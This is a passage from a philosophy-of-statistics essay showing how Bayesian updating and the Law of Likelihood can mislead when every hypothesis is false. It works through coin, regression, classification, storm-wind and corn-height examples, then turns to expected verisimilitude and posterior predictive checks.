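The requirement of a single closest hypothesis is easy to violate. Suppose a coin is fair, but the inquirer considers only the hypotheses that its chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Each has a divergence of 0.02, so they are equally bad. She starts with even odds. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, which is 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The odds are therefore

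1.5^(heads − tails)

The surplus of heads over tails averages zero, but its standard deviation after n tosses is √n. After 100 tosses, a surplus of one standard deviation is 10, which gives odds of about 58 to 1. After 10,000 tosses it is 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. A surplus of at least one standard deviation, in either direction, occurs about a third of the time.

A surplus of 10 heads in 100 tosses means that 55% were heads, and a surplus of 100 in 10,000 means that 50.5% were. So the longer series is much better evidence that the coin is fair, yet it makes the inquirer far more certain that the coin is biased towards heads. If the chance of heads were 0.6, she should expect about 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 49, and 5,050 would be practically impossible. It would be even less likely if the chance were 0.4. Bayes' rule uses only how well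 the two hypotheses fit the data relative to each other, so the posterior does not reflect how poorly they both fit.

A long series of tosses also normally produces extreme odds. The probability that the odds exceed 100 to 1 for one hypothesis or the other is 27% after 100 tosses, 91% after 10,000 and 99% after a million. Ideally the inquirer would remain undecided, since neither hypothesis is better than the other, but this becomes less likely as she collects more data.

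The inquirer also never settles on either 0.4 or 0.6. The surplus of heads over tails moves up or down by one with each toss, and with a fair coin it returns to zero infinitely often. Each return puts the odds back to even. There are about 80 returns on average in the first 10,000 tosses, but their number grows only as the square root of the number of tosses, so the gaps between them tend to get longer. The inquirer may be practically certain of 0.6 for thousands of tosses and then practically certain of 0.4 for thousands more, although the coin hasn't changed. Berk's result, as Gelman and Shalizi report it, also covers this case. When several hypotheses share the smallest divergence, the posterior can alternate between them forever.

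Exact ties must be rare, but near ties cause similar trouble for a while. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.52, so the hypothesis 0.6 is closer to the truth than 0.4. After 10,000 tosses, 0.6 is almost certain to be ahead. But there is a 31% chance that 0.4 is ahead after 100 tosses, and still a 10% chance after 1,000. There is even about a 4% chance that after 1,000 tosses the inquirer is overconfident in the worse hypothesis, with odds of more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of 0.4. If one of the two hypotheses had been true, the chance of reaching such odds in favour of the false one would have been at most 0.1%.

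Grünwald and van Ommen report that the biologist Ziheng Yang called a more general version of this the fair balance paradox, and conjectured in 2007 that it explains why Bayesian methods give overconfident posteriors for evolutionary trees. Suppose biologists want to know which two of three species separated most recently. There are three possible trees, and the biologists combine each with the same simplified account of how DNA mutates. Each position in the DNA then acts like a toss of the coin, favouring one tree a little over the others. If the three combinations are about equally far from the real process, a chance surplus of positions favouring one tree will make that tree look almost certain, and longer sequences will tend to make the false certainty more extreme. Separate analyses of two long genes could even give near-certainty for two incompatible trees.

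Even if Yang's conjecture is true, a confident result about a tree can be justified, because the posterior also approaches 1 when one tree is much closer to the process than its rivals. But a posterior of 0.99 does not by itself show whether the confidence is justified.

### An interval that is too narrow

A posterior may also settle on the right value and still be too confident along the way. Suppose an inquirer wants to estimate the mean of some measurements. Her hypotheses are all normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, differing only in their means, but the measurements really have a standard deviation of 3. The hypothesis with the smallest divergence has the correct mean, so the posterior will concentrate there.

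With a flat prior and n measurements, the posterior for the mean is a normal distribution centred on the sample average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Her 95% interval is the sample average plus or minus 1.96/√n. But the sample average actually varies around the true mean with a standard deviation of 3/√n, so the interval contains the true mean only when the average falls within 1.96/3, or 0.65, standard deviations of it. This happens about 49% of the time. More data do not improve this rate, because the interval and the error shrink together. With 900 measurements instead of 100, the interval is a third as wide and the error in the sample average is typically a third as large, so the interval still misses the true mean about half the time.

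Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, describe the general cause. For a single parameter, two quantities matter: the average curvature H of the log-likelihood per observation, and the variance I of its slope. For large n,

variance of the posterior ≈ 1 / (nH)

variance of the best-fitting value from sample to sample ≈ I / (nH²)

If the hypothesis is true, I equals H and the two variances agree. In the example H is 1 but I is 9, because the measurements have a variance of 9. Misspecification can also make the inquirer's interval too wide. If the measurements had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would contain the true mean more than 99.9% of the time.

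A rate of 49% is too low even by Bayesian standards. Some Bayesians may reply that they never promised that 95% of their intervals would contain the truth in repeated samples, since this is a frequentist standard. But an inquirer who believes her hypothesis set and her prior should expect 95% of her intervals, averaged over the means she considers possible, to contain the true mean.

She could easily avoid this error by treating the standard deviation as unknown and estimating it along with the mean. That is not enough when the hypotheses are wrong in a more complicated way. Frazier and colleagues consider a regression in which the researcher assumes that the noise has the same spread everywhere, but the spread actually varies with one of the predictors. No single spread can describe such data, so every hypothesis is still false even if the researcher estimates the spread.

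### Half the data on the right line

In that kind of regression, the posterior may not even move towards the closest hypothesis for a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this with simulated data in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), the shorter published version of their 2014 paper.

Their simplest example has one input, x, and one output, y. A fair coin toss determines how each observation is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise with a mean of zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The best prediction of y is therefore 0 for every x, and about half of the points lie exactly on the line y = 0.

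The hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with normally distributed noise of the same variance at every x. All of them are false because the data have no noise at x = 0 but do have noise elsewhere. The hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the true distribution is the flat line y = 0, with a noise variance equal to the average over the two kinds of points. It is also one of the simplest, and the prior gives the simplest group a substantial probability.

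There is a further reason to expect Bayes' rule to do well here. For any single hypothesis in a regression of this kind with noise variance σ²,

expected loss in log score = (expected squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

For a given σ², the curve with the best expected log score therefore also has the smallest expected squared error, so Bayes' rule should suit the insurer.

Yet after 100 observations the average of the curves, weighted by their posterior probabilities, swings well away from zero over much of the range. When Grünwald and van Ommen deleted the points at (0, 0), which made up half of the data and lay exactly on the correct line, the same method performed very well on the rest.

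In the main experiment, they replaced the powers of x with up to 50 separate predictors, of which only the first four mattered:

y = 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

In one version, the noise variance was 1/40 for every observation, so the hypothesis set contained the truth. In the other, every predictor and y were 0 in half of the observations, and the noise variance was 1/20 in the rest. The noise variance therefore averaged 1/40 in both versions. The closest hypothesis in both was the equation above with a noise variance of 1/40. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs.

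They recorded the squared error of the predictions, the number of predictors in the most probable model, and whether the posterior accurately estimated its own squared error. Ordinary Bayesian inference did very well on all three when the set contained the truth. When it did not, inference did very badly. The posterior moved to models with more and more predictors, although four were enough, and the predictions were less accurate than the posterior implied. According to the longer 2014 version, the average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis up to about 100 observations.

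When the maximum number of predictors was raised from 50 to 100, ordinary Bayes needed many more observations to recover if the set did not contain the truth, but did just as well as before if it did. The failure also occurred when Grünwald and van Ommen used a single model with all 50 predictors, so it does not depend on choosing between simple and complex models.

Changing the prior usually did not help. Ordinary Bayes worked well with one widely recommended prior when half of the points were at zero, but failed dramatically again when the share was a little higher. Fixing the noise variance in advance at a value well above the best one also worked. AIC, the related criterion BIC, and several forms of cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from the fitting, also had severe problems with these data, so the problem is not limited to Bayesian methods.

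Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be "evil". Anyone who plotted the points would notice the pile at (0, 0) and choose different hypotheses. When they gave those points a small variance of their own, the effect persisted but was weaker. Some evidence suggests that the effect also occurs outside simulations. They cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found that ordinary Bayes also overfitted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution measurements from London. In both data sets, the spread of the noise appeared to vary.

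### Hypercompression

At first, these results seem to contradict a simple guarantee that Bayesian forecasts cannot have a much worse log score than those of the best hypothesis. Before each observation, a Bayesian can forecast with the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by each hypothesis's current posterior probability. The product of the probabilities these averages assigned to what actually happened equals P(E), the divisor in Bayes' rule.

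The divisor in Bayes' rule is a sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, so it is at least as large as the term for the best hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, the total log score of the averaged forecasts can fall behind its score by at most log 10, or about 2.3, however long the series of data. The statistician Andrew Barron proved a similar result for hypotheses with continuous parameters, where the maximum shortfall grows very slowly with the number of observations. Neither argument assumes that any of the hypotheses is true.

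So the averaged forecasts in the regression must have had good log scores, even though most of the posterior probability was on bad hypotheses. This is possible because averaging bad hypotheses can produce a good forecast. If the inquirer with the fair coin gives 0.4 and 0.6 equal weight, her forecast of heads is 0.5, which is the true probability.

Something similar happens in the polynomial regression. Complicated curves can pass close to many of the points, so the posterior favours hypotheses with little noise. These curves nearly agree at x = 0, where half of the data lie, and disagree elsewhere, so averaging them gives a forecast that is very precise at x = 0 and more spread out at other values of x. The true process has this pattern, but no single hypothesis in the set does, because each has the same noise variance everywhere.

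The average gains a great deal in log score at x = 0, because it gives a high probability density to the value that always occurs there. At other values of x its centre is wrong and it loses some log score, but less than it gains at x = 0, so its overall log score is better than the best hypothesis's. Its squared error is worse, because squared error depends only on the centre of the forecast, and the flat line's centre was already correct at x = 0. The formula linking log score to squared error holds for each hypothesis separately but not for their average.

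Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The name comes from data compression, where a good code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome with forecast probability p. A better total log score therefore means fewer bits. In hypercompression, a code based on the averaged forecasts compresses the data further than one based on the best single hypothesis.

If the inquirer's hypothesis set and prior were right, the averaged forecasts would almost never beat the best hypothesis by a large margin. Suppose someone picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior and generates data from it. The probability that the averaged forecasts beat that hypothesis by K or more in total log score is at most e^(−K). In one run of the experiment, they led the best hypothesis by more than 30 after about 90 observations. If the set and prior were right, the probability of such a lead would be below e^(−30),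 or about one in ten trillion. The lead is therefore strong evidence that the set or the prior is wrong.

Hypercompression is possible only if an average of hypotheses can be closer to the truth than any of them alone. It cannot occur if the set of hypotheses is convex, meaning that it already contains every average of its members. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore distinguish benign misspecification, in which averaging cannot reduce the smallest divergence, from bad misspecification, in which it can. For the two coins, adding every chance between 0.4 and 0.6 makes the set convex. For a regression, the researcher would have to allow arbitrary averages of bell curves at each value of x, which is impractical. Including every average of the regression curves is not enough, because averaging two forecasts may give a distribution with two humps, whereas averaging two regression curves still gives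 a single bell curve at each x.

Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on what the inquirer wants. If she only wants forecasts with a good log score, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes in the 2014 version of their paper, because hypercompression improves those forecasts. She may also prefer to aim for the best average of the hypotheses from the start. If she wants to know which predictors matter, or to predict y with a small squared error, she needs the posterior to concentrate on the best single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen achieve this in their experiments by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior.

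### Can the failure be permanent?

In the regression experiments, ordinary Bayes eventually recovered, as De Blasi and Walker's theorem implies it must when the number of predictors is finite. It recovered more slowly with 100 predictors, and Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover if the number were unlimited. They stress that this is a conjecture, because a computer can only test finite sets of models on finite samples. They also point out that a researcher with a few hundred observations has a serious problem even if a few thousand would solve it.

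Permanent failure is possible in a different task, classification. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004), Grünwald and Langford proved that a Bayesian who sorts items into two classes can make more errors than necessary however much data she has. Their example contains one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Every bad classifier gets the easy items right. On hard items, each bad classifier does no better than guessing, and their guesses are independent of one another. The good classifier has the same error rate on easy and hard items.

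A classifier gives only an answer, so to use Bayes' rule one must turn it into a probability distribution, commonly by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every item. That is true of the good classifier but false of the bad ones, which err only on hard items. One of the resulting distributions correctly describes how the labels relate to the good classifier's answers, but none describes how the labels relate to all the information available about each item, so the set is misspecified.

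Suppose the good classifier errs 20% of the time and 70% of items are hard. Each bad classifier guesses at random on the hard items, so it errs 35% of the time overall. In a sample of 10,000 items, about 7,000 are hard, and a given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2^(−7,000). But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of roughly the first 2^7,000 on the list probably gets them all right. In the proof, the prior declines slowly enough along the list that this classifier still has a prior of roughly 2^(−7,000). Since it made no errors, its likelihood is close to 1 when the assumed error rate is near zero.

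The good classifier has a much higher prior, but it made about 2,000 errors, so its likelihood is about 0.2^2,000 × 0.8^8,000, or 2^(−7,219). The product of prior and likelihood is still larger for the lucky classifier, by a factor of very roughly 2^200, even though it will get about 35% of new items wrong. Its errors will show in a larger sample, but by then another bad classifier further down the list will have been just as lucky, and the posterior will favour that one instead.

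Grünwald and Langford show that the gap can be almost 16 percentage points, with the best classifier wrong 20% of the time and the Bayesian wrong about 36% of the time. The data are sufficient to do better, because a simple non-Bayesian method that trades off a classifier's errors against its prior differently approaches the best error rate with the same prior. The example is artificial, as Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge, and a prior that declined faster along the list could prevent the failure. But it disproves the claim that, with enough data, Bayes' rule will always find the best of a set of false hypotheses.

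## When does the likelihood favour the wrong hypothesis?

Grünwald and Langford's example of permanent failure requires an infinite list of classifiers and a carefully chosen prior. But the likelihood can favour the wrong hypothesis even when the only hypotheses are two straight lines, if "wrong" means worse for the inquirer's purpose. Vassend uses such an example against the Law of Likelihood, but first considers what the law could mean when every hypothesis is false.

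### Three versions of the law

According to all three versions that Vassend considers, evidence E favours one claim over another exactly when p(E | H₁) is greater than p(E | H₂). They differ in the claims they compare:

- Standard version: "H₁ is true" and "H₂ is true".
- Verisimilitude version: "H₁ is closest to the truth" and "H₂ is closest to the truth", out of the hypotheses in the set.
- Counterfactual version: "H₁ would be true" and "H₂ would be true", if some hypothesis in the set were true.

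Vassend argues that the standard version of the law of likelihood fails when an inquirer knows that both hypotheses are false. How evidence bears on a hypothesis always depends on what the inquirer already knows, so here no evidence can favour the truth of one hypothesis over the truth of the other. Yet one of them will usually still make the data more probable, and the law then implies that the data favour it.

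A likelihoodist can resist this argument, because Royall held that evidence may favour a hypothesis that nobody should believe. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. This was 52 times as probable if the deck consists of 52 aces of diamonds as if it is ordinary. Royall accepts that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck, but adds that a trick deck may have been so implausible beforehand that one should still believe the deck is ordinary. Someone who had inspected the deck and knew it was ordinary could say the same. The standard version may therefore survive, but it is useless to someone who knows that both hypotheses are false and wants the better one.

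The verisimilitude version is about something she does want to know. The bent coin that lands heads 10% of the time is a counterexample to it if we measure closeness in percentage points. The 1% hypothesis is closer to the truth than the 25% hypothesis, but a long series of tosses will almost certainly be far more probable under 25%. One might object that percentage points are a poor way to compare chances, but a similar objection is harder to make to the builder's measure of closeness in the storm example, because she has a good reason for using it.

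Vassend gives no separate argument against the counterfactual version, relying instead on the claim that the verisimilitude and counterfactual readings translate into each other. If "would be true" means "is true in the most similar world where some hypothesis in the set is true", the two versions do fail together. On Sprenger's own reading, which supposes that wind speeds really follow one of the lines, the likelihood is the right guide, so the law holds. But it doesn't settle which line the builder should use when wind speeds follow none of them.

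### The builder's line

A particular example shows how large the effect can be, although Vassend's argument does not depend on the shape of the true curve. Let x be the fall in pressure and y the highest wind speed, both rescaled to run from 0 for the weakest storms of interest to 1 for the strongest. The true relation is y = x², and the measurements are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Storms are spread evenly over the range of x. The hypotheses are straight lines, each with normally distributed errors that also have a standard deviation of 0.1.

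Two lines matter here. The line x − 1/6 has the smallest average squared error of any straight line, and x − 1/8 has the smallest maximum error. Their errors, measured as the true value minus the line's value, are:

| Line | Error at x = 0 | Error at x = 1/2 | Error at x = 1 | Largest error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 | 0.167 | −0.083 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.0056 |
| x − 1/8 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0073 |

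With normal errors of standard deviation σ, each storm changes the log odds between two lines by the difference in their squared errors, divided by 2σ². Measurement noise adds equally to both lines' squared errors on average. The expected change per storm in favour of x − 1/6 is therefore

(0.00729 − 0.00556) / (2 × 0.01) = 0.087

After 100 storms the expected log odds are about 8.7, or odds of roughly 5,900 to 1 for the line that is worse for the builder, but her line still has about a 5% chance of being ahead. After 1,000 storms the expected log odds are 87, or more than 10³⁷ to 1, and her line has practically no chance of being ahead. If the scale from 0 to 1 covers 100 knots, the favoured line underestimates the wind in the fiercest storms by 17 knots, and the builder's line by 12.5.

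Treating the spread of the errors as unknown would slow this but not reverse it. A different prior would not help for long either, unless it ruled out x − 1/6 and every line near it.

Whatever the true curve is, the likelihood comes to favour the line with the smallest expected squared error. As Vassend notes, only a remarkable coincidence would make this the line with the smallest maximum error. For example, if a quarter of all storms fell at x = 0, half at x = 1/2 and a quarter at x = 1, the line x − 1/8 would have both properties. The builder can't arrange this, because the builder can't choose which storms occur.

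This also shows that the insurer, who cares about average squared error, can rely on the likelihood only if the storms he will pay for resemble those on record. Suppose his policies cover only the fiercer half of the range. The likelihood calculated from all storms still comes to favour x − 1/6, but that line's average squared error on the storms he covers is sixteen times that of the line that fits them best.

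Researchers often don't state how they measure closeness to the truth, which makes it hard to tell whether the likelihood suits their purpose. Vassend gives evolutionary trees as an example. A linguist may want the tree most similar to the real network of descent and borrowing, or she may only want to know when people spoke proto-Indo-European. Most researchers now prefer likelihood methods to the older method of choosing the tree with the fewest independent repetitions of the same innovation, but Vassend doubts that likelihood methods are better for every purpose.

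### Old data and new data

The slightly bent parabola has already shown that the model with the best fit may not predict new data best. Sober (2023), in *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism*, gives another example, with two vast fields of corn. A researcher measures 100 plants from each field and finds average heights of 69 and 65 inches. She considers two models:

- Null: the average heights of the two fields are equal.
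- Diff: the average heights differ by some amount α.

Diff fits the data best when α is 4 inches, and with that value it fits better than Null. Sober is also confident that Diff is true and Null is false, since two vast fields almost certainly don't have exactly the same average height. But Null may still predict the next samples better.

Suppose heights within each field have a standard deviation of 10 inches, and the true difference between the fields' averages is half an inch. With 100 plants from each field, the difference between the sample averages has a standard error of about 1.4 inches. If the researcher uses Null to predict the difference in the next pair of samples, her average squared error is 2.25 square inches. If she instead fits α to one pair of samples and uses it to predict the next, the error is 4, because the fitted value includes the sampling error of the first pair.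 With 10,000 plants from each field, the errors would be 0.27 for Null and 0.04 for Diff, so the true model predicts better once there are enough data to estimate α well.

Forster and Sober's remedy was AIC, which subtracts the number of adjustable parameters from the best log-likelihood. The corn example shows why the correction for one parameter is 1. On the samples used for fitting, the fitted α has a higher log-likelihood than the true difference, by half a unit on average, because it also fits their random variation. That variation doesn't recur in new samples of the same size, so there the fitted α has a lower log-likelihood than the true difference, again by half a unit on average. The log-likelihood on the old samples therefore overstates the log-likelihood on the new ones by 1 on average, and each further parameter adds another 1.

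With the 4-inch difference that Sober describes and the invented standard deviation, Diff's best log-likelihood exceeds Null's by 4, so AIC favours Diff even after subtracting 1 for its extra parameter. If the sample averages had differed by only one inch, Diff's advantage would have been 0.25 before the subtraction, and AIC would have favoured Null.

AIC's correction is unreliable when the model is badly wrong. For a single parameter, the right correction is I/H, where I is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope and H is the log-likelihood's curvature. In the earlier example of an interval that was too narrow, this ratio is 9, but AIC uses 1.

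Vassend says that Forster and Sober still regard the likelihood as a good measure when the hypotheses have the same number of adjustable parameters. The storm example is meant to refute this. Neither x − 1/6 nor x − 1/8 has any adjustable parameters, so AIC ranks them as the likelihood does. More data fix the problem in the corn example, but in the storm example they make the builder more confident in the wrong line.

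### Cause and effect

Forster (2006), in *Counterexamples to a Likelihood Theory of Evidence*, claims that data can show which of two hypotheses is true even when their likelihoods are the same. If so, the likelihood leaves out part of the evidence even when one of the hypotheses being considered is true.

Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Likelihood and Consilience*, examine one of these examples in detail. There are twenty trials, and in each one a quantity X equals 4. A second quantity Y equals X plus an error of either +0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability. In ten trials Y turns out to be 3.5, and in the other ten it is 4.5. The two hypotheses are:

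- A: Y = X + U, where U is an independent error of ±0.5.
- B: X = Y + V, where V is an independent error of ±0.5.

Hypothesis A gives the observed values of Y a probability of (1/2)²⁰ given the values of X, and hypothesis B gives the observed values of X the same probability given the values of Y. Yet the data seem to show that A is true. If B were true, the error V would have to be +0.5 every time Y was 3.5 and −0.5 every time Y was 4.5, although V is supposed to be independent of Y. Forster says B lacks a consilience of inductions, the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's term for agreement between estimates of the same thing from separate groups of data. Here the trials with Y = 3.5 and those with Y = 4.5 yield opposite estimates of V.

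Zhang and Zhang reply that these two likelihoods are not comparable, because A gives probabilities for Y and B gives probabilities for X. The Law of Likelihood applies only to hypotheses about the same observations. Forster anticipated this objection and extended both hypotheses to cover X and Y together. The extended A assigns probability 1 to each observed value of X, and the extended B does the same for Y. Both likelihoods are again (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

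Each extended hypothesis has two parts. The first concerns the values of X given the values of Y. The data favour A on this part by about a million to one, because A implies that X would always be 4, while B gives each observed X a probability of 1/2. The second part concerns the values of Y. The data favour B on this part by the same factor, because B gives every observed Y a probability of 1, so the two factors cancel. The extended B is a kind of trick deck, because half of its success comes from a clause that would have fitted any values of Y.

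If each hypothesis must instead use a single distribution for all twenty trials, the best version of B gives 3.5 and 4.5 equal probability. Its likelihood falls to (1/2)⁴⁰ while A's remains (1/2)²⁰, so the likelihood now favours A by about a million to one. Zhang and Zhang prove that the difference in log-likelihood per trial equals the difference in mutual information, which measures how strongly each hypothesis's supposed cause and error depend on each other in the data. With logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is 1 for B and 0 for A. So the likelihood does reflect the lack of consilience that Forster noticed.

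This reply is convincing for examples of this kind, but it does not work for the storm example. In that example, the two lines have different likelihoods, and the line that is better for the builder has the lower likelihood.

### A broken gauge

A single bad measurement can also outweigh many good ones. Say that in storms at one pressure, the wind averages 100 knots with a standard deviation of 10. The inquirer has two hypotheses, both normal distributions. The first has the correct mean and standard deviation, and the second has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 30.

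Each ordinary reading adds 0.71 on average to the log odds for the first hypothesis, so after 50 readings the odds are typically more than 10¹⁵ to 1 in its favour. Then the gauge jams and records a wind of 0 knots. Apart from a term for the spread, a normal distribution's log score falls by half the square of the reading's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The jammed reading is 10 standard deviations from the first hypothesis's mean and 3.7 from the second's, which lowers the first's log score by 50 and the second's by 6.7. After allowing for the spreads, this one reading moves the log odds by 42 towards the second hypothesis, and the odds are now about 800 to 1 in its favour.

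If the gauge jams about once in every fifty readings, the second hypothesis forecasts the gauge's readings better by the logarithmic score, but it describes the wind less well, and the inquirer wanted to know about the wind. Squared error would still have favoured the first hypothesis, with a typical total of 15,000 over the 51 readings against 22,100 for the second. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so one sufficiently extreme reading can outweigh any advantage a hypothesis with thin tails has built up. An inquirer can include jammed gauges in her hypotheses if she foresees them, or otherwise use a loss that grows more slowly with the distance between forecast and reading.

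### Do aims belong in the utility function?

Likelihoodists and Bayesians have a general defence against these examples. They can reply that the likelihood measures what the data support, not what anyone should believe or do. On this view, a builder who fears the worst case should express that fear in her utility function, which represents how good or bad each outcome would be, and not in her assessment of the evidence. This defence extends Royall's distinction between evidence, belief and action.

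The distinction works well for the trick deck, at least if we are willing to use priors. Suppose the prior probability that the deck consists of 52 identical cards is 1%, shared equally among the 52 possible trick decks. Drawing the ace of diamonds multiplies the odds of the all-ace-of-diamonds deck against an ordinary deck by 52, but it also rules out the other 51 trick decks, so the probability that the deck is a trick deck is still 1%.

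The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014) does not think priors can always do this. In her post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, she compares a researcher who predicted an effect in a particular subgroup with one who found it by searching through many subgroups. The hypothesis may be equally plausible in both cases, and the likelihoods are the same, but the second researcher's test was much less likely to expose an error. Mayo therefore denies that the evidence is equally good. A Bayesian might answer that the results for the other subgroups are data too. In a comment on the post, Michael Lew defends likelihoods by saying that we may compare them only within one statistical model.

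Lew's restriction helps explain the storm example. If the law applies only within a model, the data favour x − 1/6 assuming that wind speeds follow some straight line with normal errors. This is Sprenger's reading again, and it saves the law by weakening its claim. But the builder still has to base a decision on that weaker claim, and the defence fails at this step.

Suppose she uses the likelihood for her beliefs and puts her aim, minimising the maximum error, in her utility function. After enough storms she is practically certain, within her model, that average wind speeds follow x − 1/6. If they do, the line with the smallest maximum error is x − 1/6 itself, with an error of 0. Her fear of the worst case doesn't change her choice, because her probabilities no longer reflect the curve.

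She could instead use her utilities to set a safety margin, but she would calculate it from the same false beliefs. Suppose she wants only one in a hundred of the fiercest storms, those at x = 1, to overload the building. Under her model, wind speeds in these storms average 0.833 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so she designs for 1.066. The real average is 1, and about a quarter of these storms will exceed the speed she designed for. If she had also estimated the standard deviation from the data, she would have chosen a larger margin, but about 11% of these storms would still exceed her design speed.

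Sober divides scientists' aims differently, into seeking true theories and seeking predictively accurate ones, and he considers both legitimate. He defends the Law of Likelihood for comparing hypotheses and uses AIC to estimate predictive accuracy. AIC changes how a model's performance on the data counts, because the researcher is asking a different question about the model. It doesn't add a utility to the likelihood after the evidence is in. Vassend wants to do the same for the builder, with an evidential measure suited to her question.

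A defender of the likelihood can accept that the builder is asking a different question and still refuse to change the measure. "x − 1/8 has the smallest maximum error" is a claim about the true curve, so to learn how probable it is, the builder needs hypotheses about that curve, which she can assess with ordinary likelihoods.

### Expected verisimilitude

The builder can carry out this plan if she widens her hypothesis set from straight lines to parabolas, a + bx + cx², which include the truth. The same hundred storms that misled her favour x² over x − 1/6 with expected log odds of 27.8, or about 10¹² to 1. She updates with the ordinary likelihood, becomes confident of a curve close to x², and then works out which straight line has the smallest maximum error from it. With enough data, this line approaches x − 1/8. She may no longer need a line, unless a building code requires a simple formula.

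Niiniluoto proposed the general form of this method in the 1980s. It treats closeness to the truth as a kind of utility and calculates its expected value. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

expected verisimilitude of H = sum over possible worlds w of p(w | E) × Tr(H, w)

where Tr(H, w) is how close H would be to the truth if w were the actual world. The probabilities belong to the possible worlds, and H needs no probability of its own.

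Suppose the builder is 90% sure that the true curve is x² and 10% sure that it is the straight line x. She scores each candidate by minus its largest error. The expected largest error is 0.225 for the line x, which is off by up to 0.25 if the truth is x² and by 0 if the truth is x. It is 0.167 for x − 1/6 and 0.125 for x − 1/8. She should therefore choose x − 1/8, even though she knows it is false and x might be true.

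The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* (2022) has a simpler example of a useful falsehood. We know there are eight planets, so "there are seven planets" has probability 0. But no false count is closer to the truth, and the claim has higher expected truthlikeness than some claims we know to be true. For example, the tautology "there are eight planets or there are not" is certain but gives no information about how many there are.

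The inquirer still has to choose the measure Tr. Niiniluoto, in *Truthlikeness for Quantitative Statements*, retells a puzzle about a horse worth a hundred crowns, which one person valued at ten crowns and another at a thousand. Galileo judged the two estimates equally extravagant, because each was wrong by a factor of ten. A buyer who loses a crown for every crown of error would consider the second estimate worse, because it is wrong by 900 crowns and the first by 90. In this method, however, the choice of measure affects only the utilities, which is where the defenders of the likelihood wanted the inquirer's aims to enter.

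Vassend grants that expected verisimilitude may avoid the problem with the storms but thinks it often can't be applied. The formula requires p(w | E) for every possible world, so the builder would have to list every possible relation between pressure and wind speed and give each a probability. Scientists have only a few simple families of curves.

One reply is that the inquirer needs probabilities only for the possibilities within her conceptual framework, rather than for every possible world. *Successful science without miracles* allows this by defining truthlikeness relative to a target, which is the complete truth that a given framework can express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a framework sorts individuals into a finite number of kinds, and every kind that exists has turned up in the data, expected truthlikeness gets arbitrarily close to actual truthlikeness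 as evidence accumulates. But philosophers have worked this out in detail only for very simple languages. If the builder's framework contains only straight lines, restricting the target to it brings back the original problem.

Vassend's objection also sets a higher standard than the builder needs. If some parabola stays within 0.01 of the true curve over the whole range, and she uses it in place of the truth, her estimate of any line's largest error will be wrong by at most 0.01, which is accurate enough for her purpose. But the likelihood may not favour that parabola. When no parabola is exactly true, it again favours the one with the smallest average squared error, which may miss the true curve by more than 0.01 in the fiercest storms. The conflict between her aim and the likelihood remains, but for a smooth curve like this one it will usually be much smaller than it was with straight lines.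 It is harder to see a comparable approach for a linguist, who would have to assign probabilities to all the ways in which languages can borrow from one another.

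## Can Bayesians keep the rule by checking and enlarging their hypotheses?

The builder avoids most of her trouble by replacing straight lines with parabolas. Bayes' rule could not have led her to this change, because it only moves probability among the hypotheses she already has. Many working statisticians accept this limit and work in two steps. They use Bayes' rule with the ordinary likelihood within a hypothesis set, then compare the set with the data and replace it if it fails in a way that matters to them.

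### Checking a fitted model

The statistician George Box gave this division a mathematical form in 1980. A hypothesis set and a prior, which together make up what Box calls the model, assign a joint probability to each parameter value θ and each possible data set y. That probability has two factors:

p(θ, y) = p(θ | y) × p(y)

The first factor is the posterior, which Box used to estimate θ on the assumption that the model is right. The second is the divisor in Bayes' rule, the probability of the data under the model as a whole. Box used it to criticise the model. Its absolute size means little, as with any likelihood, but the model is suspect if the real data are far more extreme in some respect than the data sets the model would usually produce.

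Box's check depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is very spread out, the model could have produced almost anything, and few data sets will look extreme. A common alternative, the posterior predictive check, uses the fitted model instead. Gelman and Shalizi describe how it works:

1. Compute the posterior from the data as usual.
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior and use it to simulate a new data set of the same size. Repeat this thousands of times.
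3. Choose a statistic T, which is any number one can calculate from a data set.
4. Compare T for the real data with T for the simulated data. The share of simulated data sets that are at least as extreme is the posterior predictive p-value.

In an example from Nalborczyk's *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, a psychologist offers 90 appointments over a week, and 55 participants turn up. Under each hypothesis, all participants have the same probability θ of turning up, independently of one another. With a mild prior centred on one half, the posterior for θ has a mean of 61% and a 95% interval from about 51% to 70%. This posterior depends only on the total, so it would be exactly the same, and look just as reasonable, if the first 55 people had come and the last 35 had stayed away.

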